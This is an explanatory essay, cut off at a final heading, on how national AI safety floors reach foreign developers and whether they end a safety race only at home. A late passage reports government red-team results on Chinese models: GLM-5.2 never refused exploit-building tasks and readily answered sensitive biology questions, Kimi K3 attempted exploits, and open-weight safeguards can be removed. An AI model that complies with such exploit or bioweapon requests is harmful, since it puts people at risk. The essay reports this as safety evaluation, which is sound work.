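# National AI safety floors and developers in other countries

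## What a national safety floor is and why foreign rivals complicate it

A national AI safety floor is a set of minimum safety duties that a law imposes on every AI developer within a government's reach. A floor might require developers to test new models for dangerous abilities, publish a plan for managing their risks, report serious incidents to an authority, or open their work to an outside auditor. Developers may do more, and some do. Supporters of floors often argue that competition pushes developers to spend less on safety than they would prefer, and that a common minimum removes this pressure. This argument is fairly simple when all the serious competitors are under one government, but in AI they are under different governments.

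### The floors in force

Most floors single out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers tend to use proxies such as the amount of computation used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A Utah bill that failed in 2026 used the same threshold and would have put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Under either bill, the heaviest duties would fall on a few large firms that watch each other closely.

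By early December 2026 the European Union, three American states, South Korea and China had safety floors in force or enacted. The EU's AI Act dates from 2024, and its transparency rules for general-purpose models already apply. The United States has no federal statute, but under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must make their safety frameworks public and tell the state about critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and China has required security assessments of some public generative AI services since 2023.

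That last point could change, though probably not soon. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that several bills were circulating, with no consensus on which core ideas could reach final legislation. The accord that President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed in September is voluntary. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January, but Trump has resisted anything he thinks might hold the industry back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one sponsor of the FRONTIER Act is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. People in Washington call this "floor preemption", a phrase about Congress and the states that has little to do with rivals abroad.

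The state laws still matter nationally. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, supports all three. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), hopes that states will converge on "a de facto national baseline" that Congress can later write into federal law.

Floors also vary considerably in strictness. California's is mostly about disclosure. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would go further and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, proposes a system similar to aviation regulation, in which outside experts would test each model above a computing threshold and the government could block its release. How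 much a floor can affect a race depends partly on which of these it resembles.

### How a common duty ends a race

For safety purposes, a race is a contest in which each developer cuts safety work because it fears a rival will get ahead. Ordinary competition need not be like this. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, assume that being first brings a real advantage, but they concede that this may be false, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and often do better. Where the advantage does exist, a company that cuts safety work to move faster improves its own expected position and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. They end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier systems. This can happen even if there is no final goal to reach first, because staying ahead can be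 enough of a reward.

Askell and her co-authors write the choice as a game between two companies. Each can keep up an acceptable level of safety work or cut it. Let p be the probability that a company assigns to its rival keeping safety work up. Let a be the company's payoff if both keep it up, b if only the company itself does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. The company does better to keep up its safety work when

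p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Some invented numbers show what a floor changes. The table gives one company's payoffs, and the rival faces the same ones.

| The company's choice | Rival keeps up safety work | Rival cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps up safety work | 3 | 0 |
| Cuts it, no law | 4 | 1 |
| Cuts it, and pays a fine of 2 | 2 | −1 |

Without a law, keeping up safety work is worth 3p to a company and cutting it is worth 3p + 1, where p is the probability that its rival keeps up safety work. The company therefore cuts, however much it trusts its rival. The rival reasons the same way, so both end with 1 when both could have had 3. A fine of 2 lowers the value of cutting to 3p − 1, so keeping up safety work is worth more at every value of p, and both companies get 3. Neither loses ground to the other, because the law slows both.

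A disclosure law like California's instead leaves the level of safety work largely to the company and makes it visible, which can change p. With the payoffs above, changing p achieves nothing in a single round, because the company cuts safety work whatever p is. But if mutual safety were worth 5 instead of 3, keeping up safety work would be the better choice once p exceeded one half, and seeing what the rival does might raise p that far. Real companies also interact repeatedly, so a company that sees a rival cut safety work can respond by cutting its own. Askell and colleagues think repeated interaction generally makes cooperation easier than a one-off game suggests.

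Drug companies are the usual real-world comparison. They compete hard to reach the market first, yet rarely race to the bottom on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to strict approval rules, heavy liability and buyers who prefer proven medicines, and finds that AI development lacks these mechanisms. Askell and colleagues give much the same account, calling it the "most plausible explanation". Neither source tests this explanation, and drugs differ from AI in ways that may matter, but the explanation fits the logic of the table.

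Some developers now ask for common duties. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI urged California to add rules to SB 53 to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". A company that wants to spend more on safety without falling behind would ask for this, but so might a large company that can afford compliance more easily than its competitors.

### Rivals beyond the law's reach

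The fine in the example applies to both companies. If the rival is instead in a country without such a law, and the other numbers stay the same, it pays no fine and keeps cutting safety work. The home company still complies, because complying gives it 0 and breaking the law gives it −1. Each company had 1 before the law, but now the home company has 0 and the foreign one has 4.

A home developer is based in the country that sets the floor, and a foreign developer is based elsewhere. A country's law can still reach foreign companies. The EU's AI Act, for instance, applies to organisations anywhere whose systems people use in the EU. But a duty binds only those within the law's reach, and here the comparison with drugs is weaker. A regulator can require every manufacturer that sells in its country to pass the same tests, wherever the factory is, and a drug that nobody sells there has little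 effect on competition for local patients. A foreign AI developer might never sell anything in the country and still be the rival that home developers fear.

Governments may be racing as well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of expert opinion, includes "state-like actors" among the competitors in its definition of an AI race. Fining companies does not change what a foreign government wants from its own developers.

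This worry has been influential in American politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues against sacrificing oversight for speed, collects examples. OpenAI warned that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive development to places with minimal oversight. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, complained that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." By September 2026 OpenAI had come to support mandatory national rules, but Lehane still asked that they avoid "driving innovation overseas".

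The invented numbers may overstate the problem. They rest on the simplification that safety work is all or nothing and purely a burden, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge in their own model. If a floor takes little time away from development, the home company's 0 rises to nearly 1 and the complaint becomes much weaker. The foreign company might also keep up safety work for its own reasons, such as its reputation, its customers or its own government's rules.

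Third, the distance between competitors matters. Askell and colleagues cite earlier modelling by Stuart Armstrong and others in which a frontrunner takes more risks when a competitor is close behind. A developer with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed and could comply with a floor without much danger of being overtaken. American commentators disagree about how close the foreign rivals are. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that Chinese laboratories were "right on our heels", helped by distillation, the training of smaller models to mimic larger ones. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay from September 2026, argues that China is "too far behind" for a Western slowdown to do much harm. If Chhabra is right about distillation, a developer that catches up with less computing power might stay under a threshold like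 10^26 operations even where the law does apply to it.

### Who counts as foreign

Most leading AI developers are based outside the EU, and most of those are American. In *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Hajdari lists Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the firms that have voluntarily aligned with parts of the EU's code of practice for AI to keep their access to the European market. European companies such as France's Mistral also build general-purpose models, but a floor that bound only them would leave out most frontier developers. So the EU worries less about putting its own companies at a disadvantage than about whether it can enforce its law against American ones.

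The United States is in nearly the opposite position. Most of the leading developers are based there, so an American floor would cover much of the frontier from its first day, and the main foreign rivals are Chinese. In a paper on the two countries' prospects in 2028, Anthropic says that democracies must lead in AI and warns against making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and asks for binding legislation, but also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic has a commercial interest in both points, though that does not make either of them wrong.

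China's rivals are mainly American, and proposals for shared restraint can look like attempts to gain an advantage over it. When Amodei called for a slower pace in a September 2026 essay, the state-run Global Times, as quoted by Alberto, called this an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The suspicion is understandable, since The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that the essay also backed restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

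### Three possible outcomes

When a government sets a safety floor but strong rivals operate abroad, the floor may end the race only among domestic developers. They stop undercutting one another on safety, while foreign developers carry on as before. The benefit depends on how many of the leading developers are domestic. It would be large for the United States and rather small for the EU, unless European law also binds American developers.

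The race may also move abroad. Home developers could shift training or releases to a country with fewer rules, customers and investors could turn to foreign suppliers, or foreign developers could speed up because they see an opening. Askell and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2019, writing that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so national regulation might lead governments to compete for them. They also cite research finding that such competition sometimes raises standards. If enough activity shifted abroad, a floor could leave the world with more dangerous development than before.

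The floor may also restrain developers abroad. Foreign companies might apply one country's strict rule to everything they make, other governments might copy it, or the first government might attach conditions to access to its market, chips or models. Several developers' proposals depend on some version of this. Lehane writes that industry standards "must ultimately also extend beyond national borders". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes starting with one company's own commitments, then setting common standards among developers in democratic countries, then coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

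These outcomes can occur together. Under the same European rule, an American developer with large European sales might change its practice everywhere, a Chinese developer with no European customers might ignore the rule, and a European start-up might train its next model elsewhere. Different duties in the same law can also have different effects abroad. A safety framework that a developer publishes for California is available to readers everywhere, but a duty to delay a release until the tests are finished holds back only the developers who must obey it and gives the others time to catch up.

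## Which foreign developers a national rule reaches

Even a law that covers "every developer" needs a hook, lawyers' informal term for a fact that ties a developer to the country. The hook might be training a model in the country, selling it there, doing other business there, or producing output that people there use. Most safety floors also have a size test that exempts small companies from the heavier duties. A foreign rival outside the hook can cut safety work without being fined, like the company the law didn't reach in the earlier example.

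A jurisdictional hook determines only whether a company owes a duty. Enforcing that duty is a separate problem, and a harder one when the company has no staff or property in the country.

### Where the model is developed

New York's RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It would probably cover a British company whose New York engineers help train a model, as well as a company with no New York engineers that offers its model to New Yorkers. It is unclear how little work would count as "in part". The state's Department of Financial Services could settle this, since the amended act gives it broad rulemaking power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI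 Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* suggests that the territorial limit may help the act withstand legal challenges.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", with no mention of place (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Read literally, this covers a laboratory in Shanghai with no Californian customers. A court would probably not read it that way, because California's courts presume that state statutes do not govern conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it. A foreign developer that sells access to Californians is probably covered and one with no connection to the state probably isn't, but many cases in between are uncertain.

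The EU's AI Act depends very little on where a model is developed. *Article 2* excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory in Paris therefore has few obligations during training that one in Seattle does not. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful models. A developer may learn this before training ends. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission had promised to clarify the duties that apply during development, but that its guidelines do not explain them in any significant way.

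If a duty depends on where a model is trained, developers can avoid it by training elsewhere. Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, in the English High Court, alleging that it had copied Getty's photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped that claim during the 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It also argued that the finished model was itself an infringing copy, which Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this in November 2025 because the model does not store the photographs. On that ruling, a British developer was not liable under British copyright law for what it did on computers abroad. A safety duty tied to the place of training would have the same gap, and domestic developers could use it as easily as foreign ones.

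The EU tried to close this gap for copyright. Recital 106, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, states that anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever the training took place. The aim is to prevent providers from gaining an advantage in the EU market by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's. The argument for a safety floor is similar. But recitals guide the interpretation of a law without creating duties of their own, and Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) lists the extraterritorial reach of copyright law among the controversies that the model rules have caused.

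### Where the model is sold

The EU AI Act reaches foreign developers mainly by covering any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and releases it under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time.

The Commission interprets placing a model on the EU market broadly. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* lists the Commission's examples, which include offering a model through a programming interface, a cloud service, a mobile app or a public repository, and copying it onto a customer's own computers. A model can count even if it is free. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission gives developers until August 2027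 to comply for models that reached the market before August 2025.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The representative keeps the model's technical documentation available and deals with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must resign and tell the AI Office if it believes the provider is breaking the Act. Friedl (2025) describes the requirement to appoint a representative as an established pattern in EU law, also found in the rules on data protection, online platforms and medical devices.

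South Korea's AI Basic Act reaches further in one respect, because it applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company without a Korean address must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any of the thresholds set by government decree: 1 trillion won in total annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea. A foreign developer below these thresholds can still have duties under the Act without needing a representative in Korea.

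China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Under Article 20, if a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking. An American developer that stays out of the Chinese market has no obligations under the Measures.

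### Where the output is used

The AI Act also covers providers and users of AI systems in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". According to Slaughter and May, part of the purpose was to stop companies from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back only the results. But the wording is much broader. The firm gives the example of a single piece of AI-generated content, made in India or the United States, that someone shares on social media in the EU.

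*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) notes that the Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article itself has only "used". It contrasts this with EU data protection law, which covers foreign companies only if they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. The Commission has since softened the position a little, with transparency guidelines stating that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not be enough by itself to make the Act apply. Slaughter and May doubt that a developer could prove a use was unauthorised just by pointing to its terms of service.

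The EU AI Act's coverage of AI output used in Europe has limited effect on frontier safety because it applies to AI systems, meaning applications such as chatbots. The duties to test powerful models and report incidents fall on providers of general-purpose models, and the Act covers those providers when they place a model on the EU market. A foreign developer that keeps its model out of Europe might therefore have to mark AI-generated images that end up there, but on the wording of Article 2 it would not have to run safety tests on the model that produced them.

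### Doing business in the country

A government can also apply its law based on a company's ties to its territory. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which concerned discrimination in automated decisions, defined a developer partly as a person doing business in the state. A law based on such ties can cover models that the company never offers locally, while a law based on the local market generally covers only the products on sale there.

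SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. If a court held that the statute covered a foreign company because of its sales in the state, the text would not exempt a more advanced model that the company used only at its headquarters. No court has decided this, and the company would have a fair argument that California was regulating conduct elsewhere.

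### Size

Thresholds matter here because foreign developers may be funded differently from American ones. The table lists the tests that determine which developers owe the heavier duties. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the original version of New York's act, and PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* describes the amended one. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the framework behind Anthropic's draft federal bill.

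| Law or proposal | Computing used in training | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | No test |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million |
| New York, December 2025 | Over 10^26, or a distilled model that cost over $5 million to train | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models |
| New York, amended March 2026 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million |
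| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | "Very large models" | AI revenue over $500 million, or AI research spending over $1 billion |

A revenue test reaches companies with large sales. SB 53 counts all revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a laboratory inside a conglomerate like Alibaba easily meets the threshold. An independent laboratory funded by investors or a government might not, however capable its model. New York's original test would have covered that laboratory because it counted spending. Anthropic's proposal would also cover it if the laboratory spent enough on research.

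New York also dropped its clause on distilled models when it aligned the act with California's. These models need far less computing than the larger ones they mimic, so they can now fall below the threshold. The EU's computing threshold has the same weakness because, according to Slaughter and May, computing used for the larger model doesn't count towards the smaller one's total. But the Commission, unlike California, can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

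These gaps could spread as other states copy the same definitions. Illinois based its 2026 law on California's and New York's, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Outsiders also have trouble checking how much computing a developer used. But SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it recommends updates each year, to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a definition applies.

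### The federal drafts

The main proposals in Congress leave their effect on foreign developers largely unspecified. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act (mentioned in Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The same two representatives later introduced the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes the bill's power to halt the deployment of dangerous models but mentions no rule for foreign developers.

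Even less is public about the Senate's version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models and let the government block some releases. The report named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as holders of such models. Senators had published no text by then, and two weeks later *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether they could introduce a bill before the November election. Baker Botts's description of Anthropic's draft includes size thresholds and a large role for the Department of Commerce, but no test of nationality or location.

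A law that does not mention foreign companies would probably still apply to them, but it might not cover what they do abroad. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. If the law regulated the release of models, a Chinese company that released one to American customers would probably have to comply. It is less clear that a rule on training would apply to a company that trained its models abroad. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend work on a model could stop an American laboratory's training run while a laboratory in Hangzhou continued the same work. Congress could explicitly extend the law to training abroad, but it would then need a way to enforce it there.

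Federal oversight of new models is formally voluntary for now. A June 2026 executive order envisions the government seeing certain frontier models 30 days before release. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) advises anyone developing models for use in the United States to consider whether the order might apply to them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, claims that despite the voluntary arrangement the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A foreign developer releasing from abroad would be harder to stop informally.

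### Hard cases

Suppose a foreign start-up trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, sells access in California and has revenue of $100 million a year. SB 53 makes it a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a basic report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to write a safety framework. The statute's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the start-up would not face one for breaching its duties. If it sold the same model in the EU, it would have the full set of systemic-risk duties, because they don't depend on revenue. If the model took just under 10^26 operations to train, the start-up would have no frontier-developer duties in California or New York but would still be well above the EU's threshold.

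A model that a company trains abroad and uses only internally is harder for national rules to reach. The Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A foreign laboratory that uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research seems to meet neither condition, although this might be disputed if the company sold the resulting software in Europe. New York's act does not apply if nobody develops, deploys or operates the model in the state. SB 53's duties on internal use cover exactly this case, but only if the company has enough connection to California for the statute to apply. A laboratory with no business in any of these places has no duties under these rules.

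This gap is significant because a developer can gain on its rivals by using a powerful model privately. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) argues that calls for AI regulation confuse the use of AI with its development. Governments can and already do regulate the use of AI at home, but the development of more capable systems around the world is much less open to traditional regulation. The market hooks support his argument fairly well, since they take effect at about the point where development ends.

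Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a home company may run a foreign developer's model, which raises the question of who is responsible for it. If a Chinese developer posts its weights on a public repository and a European cloud company hosts them for customers, the Chinese developer usually remains responsible under the EU's rules. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports one exception, for developers that explicitly exclude distribution in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a developer's model into its own system and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider.

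If the cloud company only hosts the weights, it generally has no duties for the model. The Act has separate roles for importers and distributors, but according to Freshfields they apply only to AI systems, not to general-purpose models. A company that modifies the weights becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training, and even then its duties cover only the modification. The Chinese developer may also have few duties. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and need no representative, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

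The American state laws also put the duty on whoever trained the model. Hosting a Chinese model in a New York data centre arguably counts as operating it in the state, which could bring its developer under the RAISE Act even if another company runs the server. In California, the host has no duties under SB 53 unless it trains the model further. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so a Californian company that made a small change to a foreign frontier model could, on one reading, become a frontier developer. The statute does not clearly settle whether a company must count computing used by the original developer.

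A foreign army that trains a model for its own use has no duties under the AI Act, South Korea's law or SB 53, and legal immunity would usually protect it from a lawsuit anyway. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is involved, and South Korea has a similar exclusion. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A company that sells one model to both soldiers and the public must still meet the ordinary duties for the public version.

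Some research exclusions do not cover foreign developers. The AI Act excludes models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, in any country. New York's exemption, according to PolicyRisk, covers accredited New York colleges and universities, along with a named research consortium and institute. A foreign university would have to rely on the territorial test to avoid the law.

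### Owing a duty and being made to perform it

California's Attorney General must sue to collect a penalty under SB 53, and the court must first find that a foreign company has enough contact with the state to be sued there. Even if the state wins, a judgment against a company with no assets in the United States could go unpaid, because courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. European data protection authorities have repeatedly fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company without a European office, and have had trouble collecting.

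Authorised representatives are meant to make this easier, and they give the AI Office an address, a set of documents and someone to question. Slaughter and May warns that the role goes beyond "acting as a mailbox" and brings its own liability considerations. But the foreign company has to appoint the representative, and a company that intends to ignore the Act can also ignore the requirement in Article 54 to appoint one. The requirement works best on companies that already want to sell in Europe lawfully, which include most of the large American developers. These companies also tend to have European offices and revenue that a regulator can reach directly.

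When a cloud company offers a Chinese model in Europe, the developer that owes the safety duties may have no property, staff or sales there. The cloud company has all three but usually owes no duty for the model. A government that wanted to hold someone within its reach responsible for the model would have to put a duty on the cloud company.

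## The argument that a floor ends the race only at home

The argument has five steps:

1. Home developers cut safety work mainly because they fear each other.
2. A floor costs them all about the same, so it ends that contest without changing who leads.
3. The floor does not bind the foreign rival.
4. The rival is close enough for the lost time to matter.
5. Home developers therefore stay under pressure to race, now from abroad.

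Opponents of regulation treat this argument as a reason to have no floor, or a very light one, but some supporters of regulation accept much of it. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, that the warning that China would "just jump ahead" if the United States slowed down was "absolutely correct". He was looking for a way to have legislation and still keep the American lead.

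President Trump made the argument in a *60 Minutes* interview on the Friday after the November 2026 midterm elections (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). He said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America in "a deep second position" to China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Asked whether competition with China justified accepting AI's risks, he said China would keep developing the technology anyway (Arab48, *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة*, 2026).

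### Whom home developers fear

If American developers cut safety work mostly out of fear of China, a floor would not end the race even at home, because Chinese competition would remain. Some of them express this fear. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning to the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

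The rankings suggest that the leading American companies have more reason to watch each other than to watch Chinese developers. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked third in the world, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If Anthropic had paused then, other American companies would probably have passed it before any Chinese company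 did.

This evidence is indirect, since a ranking shows who is ahead, not whom executives worry about. It also hides differences between companies. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked above the models of every American developer except two.

Abiri thinks the talk of China is largely a lobbying argument. In his account, technology companies invoke the race because they prefer freedom to accountability, and politicians invoke it because it makes a simple story. He may be right about some of them, but a company that finds the threat useful can also believe in it.

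### Whether the cost falls evenly

A floor keeps the home developers in the same order only if it delays them by similar amounts. Suppose one company leads another by a month. The floor delays the leader by two months, but delays the second company by only half a month because it already does most of the required tests. The second company is now half a month ahead. The former leader cannot regain its lead by skipping the tests, but it can still cut any safety work that the law doesn't require.

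Regulation can burden some companies much more than others. According to *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, an article from the Washington think tank ITIF, Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours, a year's work for 355 engineers, on complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act. The Act singled out five American companies and only one Chinese service. ITIF concludes that such rules take engineers away from American AI, while China's state-backed competitors "operate under no comparable burden at home".

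However, the Digital Markets Act is a competition law for large online platforms, and ITIF does not show how many of those engineers would otherwise have worked on AI. Its figure is good evidence that European regulation can be expensive for American companies, but weak evidence about safety floors, whose main duties so far are much narrower.

### Which duties slow a developer

Most of the duties now in force probably take very little time away from development. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident is work for lawyers and safety staff, who can do it while a model trains. An annual audit is similar, although engineers have to answer the auditor's questions.

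If a developer must test a model before release, the tests use computing power and specialists that it could have put to other work, and they can delay the release. But the developer can usually train its next model and use the finished one internally during the tests, so a late release does not necessarily slow its research.

If the FRONTIER Act let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, the developer might lose months of training, and nobody could predict how many. The fear of falling behind is most reasonable as an objection to this kind of power, and much less convincing as an objection to a disclosure law.

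Abiri goes further, claiming that well-designed regulation consistently helps innovation. He cites a pilot of a US government framework for managing AI risks, in which 67% of participants said it had streamlined their processes. He also cites a study of financial start-ups that tried out products under a regulator's supervision, which found a 15% increase in their funding. But the framework is voluntary and the start-ups were not building frontier models, so neither finding shows what a binding testing duty would do to a company like OpenAI. It seems safer to conclude that such a duty would cause little delay than that it would cause none.

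### Whether the rival does the safety work anyway

Trump also told CBS that "China has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. That is too strong, because China requires security assessments, but an American floor could still require more than Chinese law does. The floor's effect on the race depends on whether Chinese developers do the work it would require.

The evidence so far is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, and none of the publicly available attacks hijacked it when it worked as an agent. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions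 more often than the American models did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits either.

These tests measured how the finished models behave, which is only part of what a floor covers. They do not show how much testing Z.ai or Moonshot did before release. The safeguards also matter less for open-weight models, because anyone running such a model can remove them.

### What lost time costs

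Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes an essay in which Amodei writes that a slowdown among democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over China. If the slowdown exceeds that lead, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead.

Suppose two home developers each lose two months to testing, so neither gains on the other. A foreign rival that was six months behind them is now four months behind. But if the rival was only one month behind, it is now one month ahead. The table shows the home developers' remaining lead in months, and a minus sign means the rival has overtaken them.

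| Rival's lag before the floor | Floor costs half a month | Floor costs two months | Floor costs six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5 | −1 | −5 |
| 4 months | 3.5 | 2 | −2 |
| 6 months | 5.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 months | 7.5 | 6 | 2 |

The argument is therefore strong only when the rival is very close or the floor causes a very long delay. Trump said in the CBS interview that China was about a year behind, according to Arab48. On that estimate, a floor would have to delay American developers by more than a year to put them in second place, and by even more to put them far behind.

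The table assumes that developers lose the time once. A floor that slows them permanently is more serious, because the rival gains on them every month. If the home developers' pace falls by a fraction s and the rival's does not change, the rival makes up a lead of L months in L ÷ s months. With a six-month lead, the rival draws level after five years if the slowdown is a tenth, two years if it is a quarter, and one year if it is a half.

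A testing duty may delay a developer once or in every release cycle, depending on how it organises its work. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and has to test each one for two months. If its researchers work on the next model during the tests, every release comes two months later, but the delay doesn't grow. If they have to wait for the results, each cycle takes eight months instead of six. The company's pace falls by a quarter, and a rival still releasing every six months would erase a six-month lead in two years.

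The argument so far assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's, which may be wrong. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models through distillation, according to The Korea Times. If that is how they keep up, a floor that delays American releases also delays the models they learn from. If half of any American delay passed to the rival this way, a two-month delay would let a rival one month behind catch up with the leader but not overtake it.

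Nobody outside the companies knows how large this effect is, and Tom's Hardware notes that several Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. Kimi K3's results give some indirect evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that the model did well on general benchmarks but badly on hacking tests. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Claude's answers would have seen few good examples of hacking. But Moonshot might also just have put less effort into hacking skills.

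### How far behind the Chinese developers are

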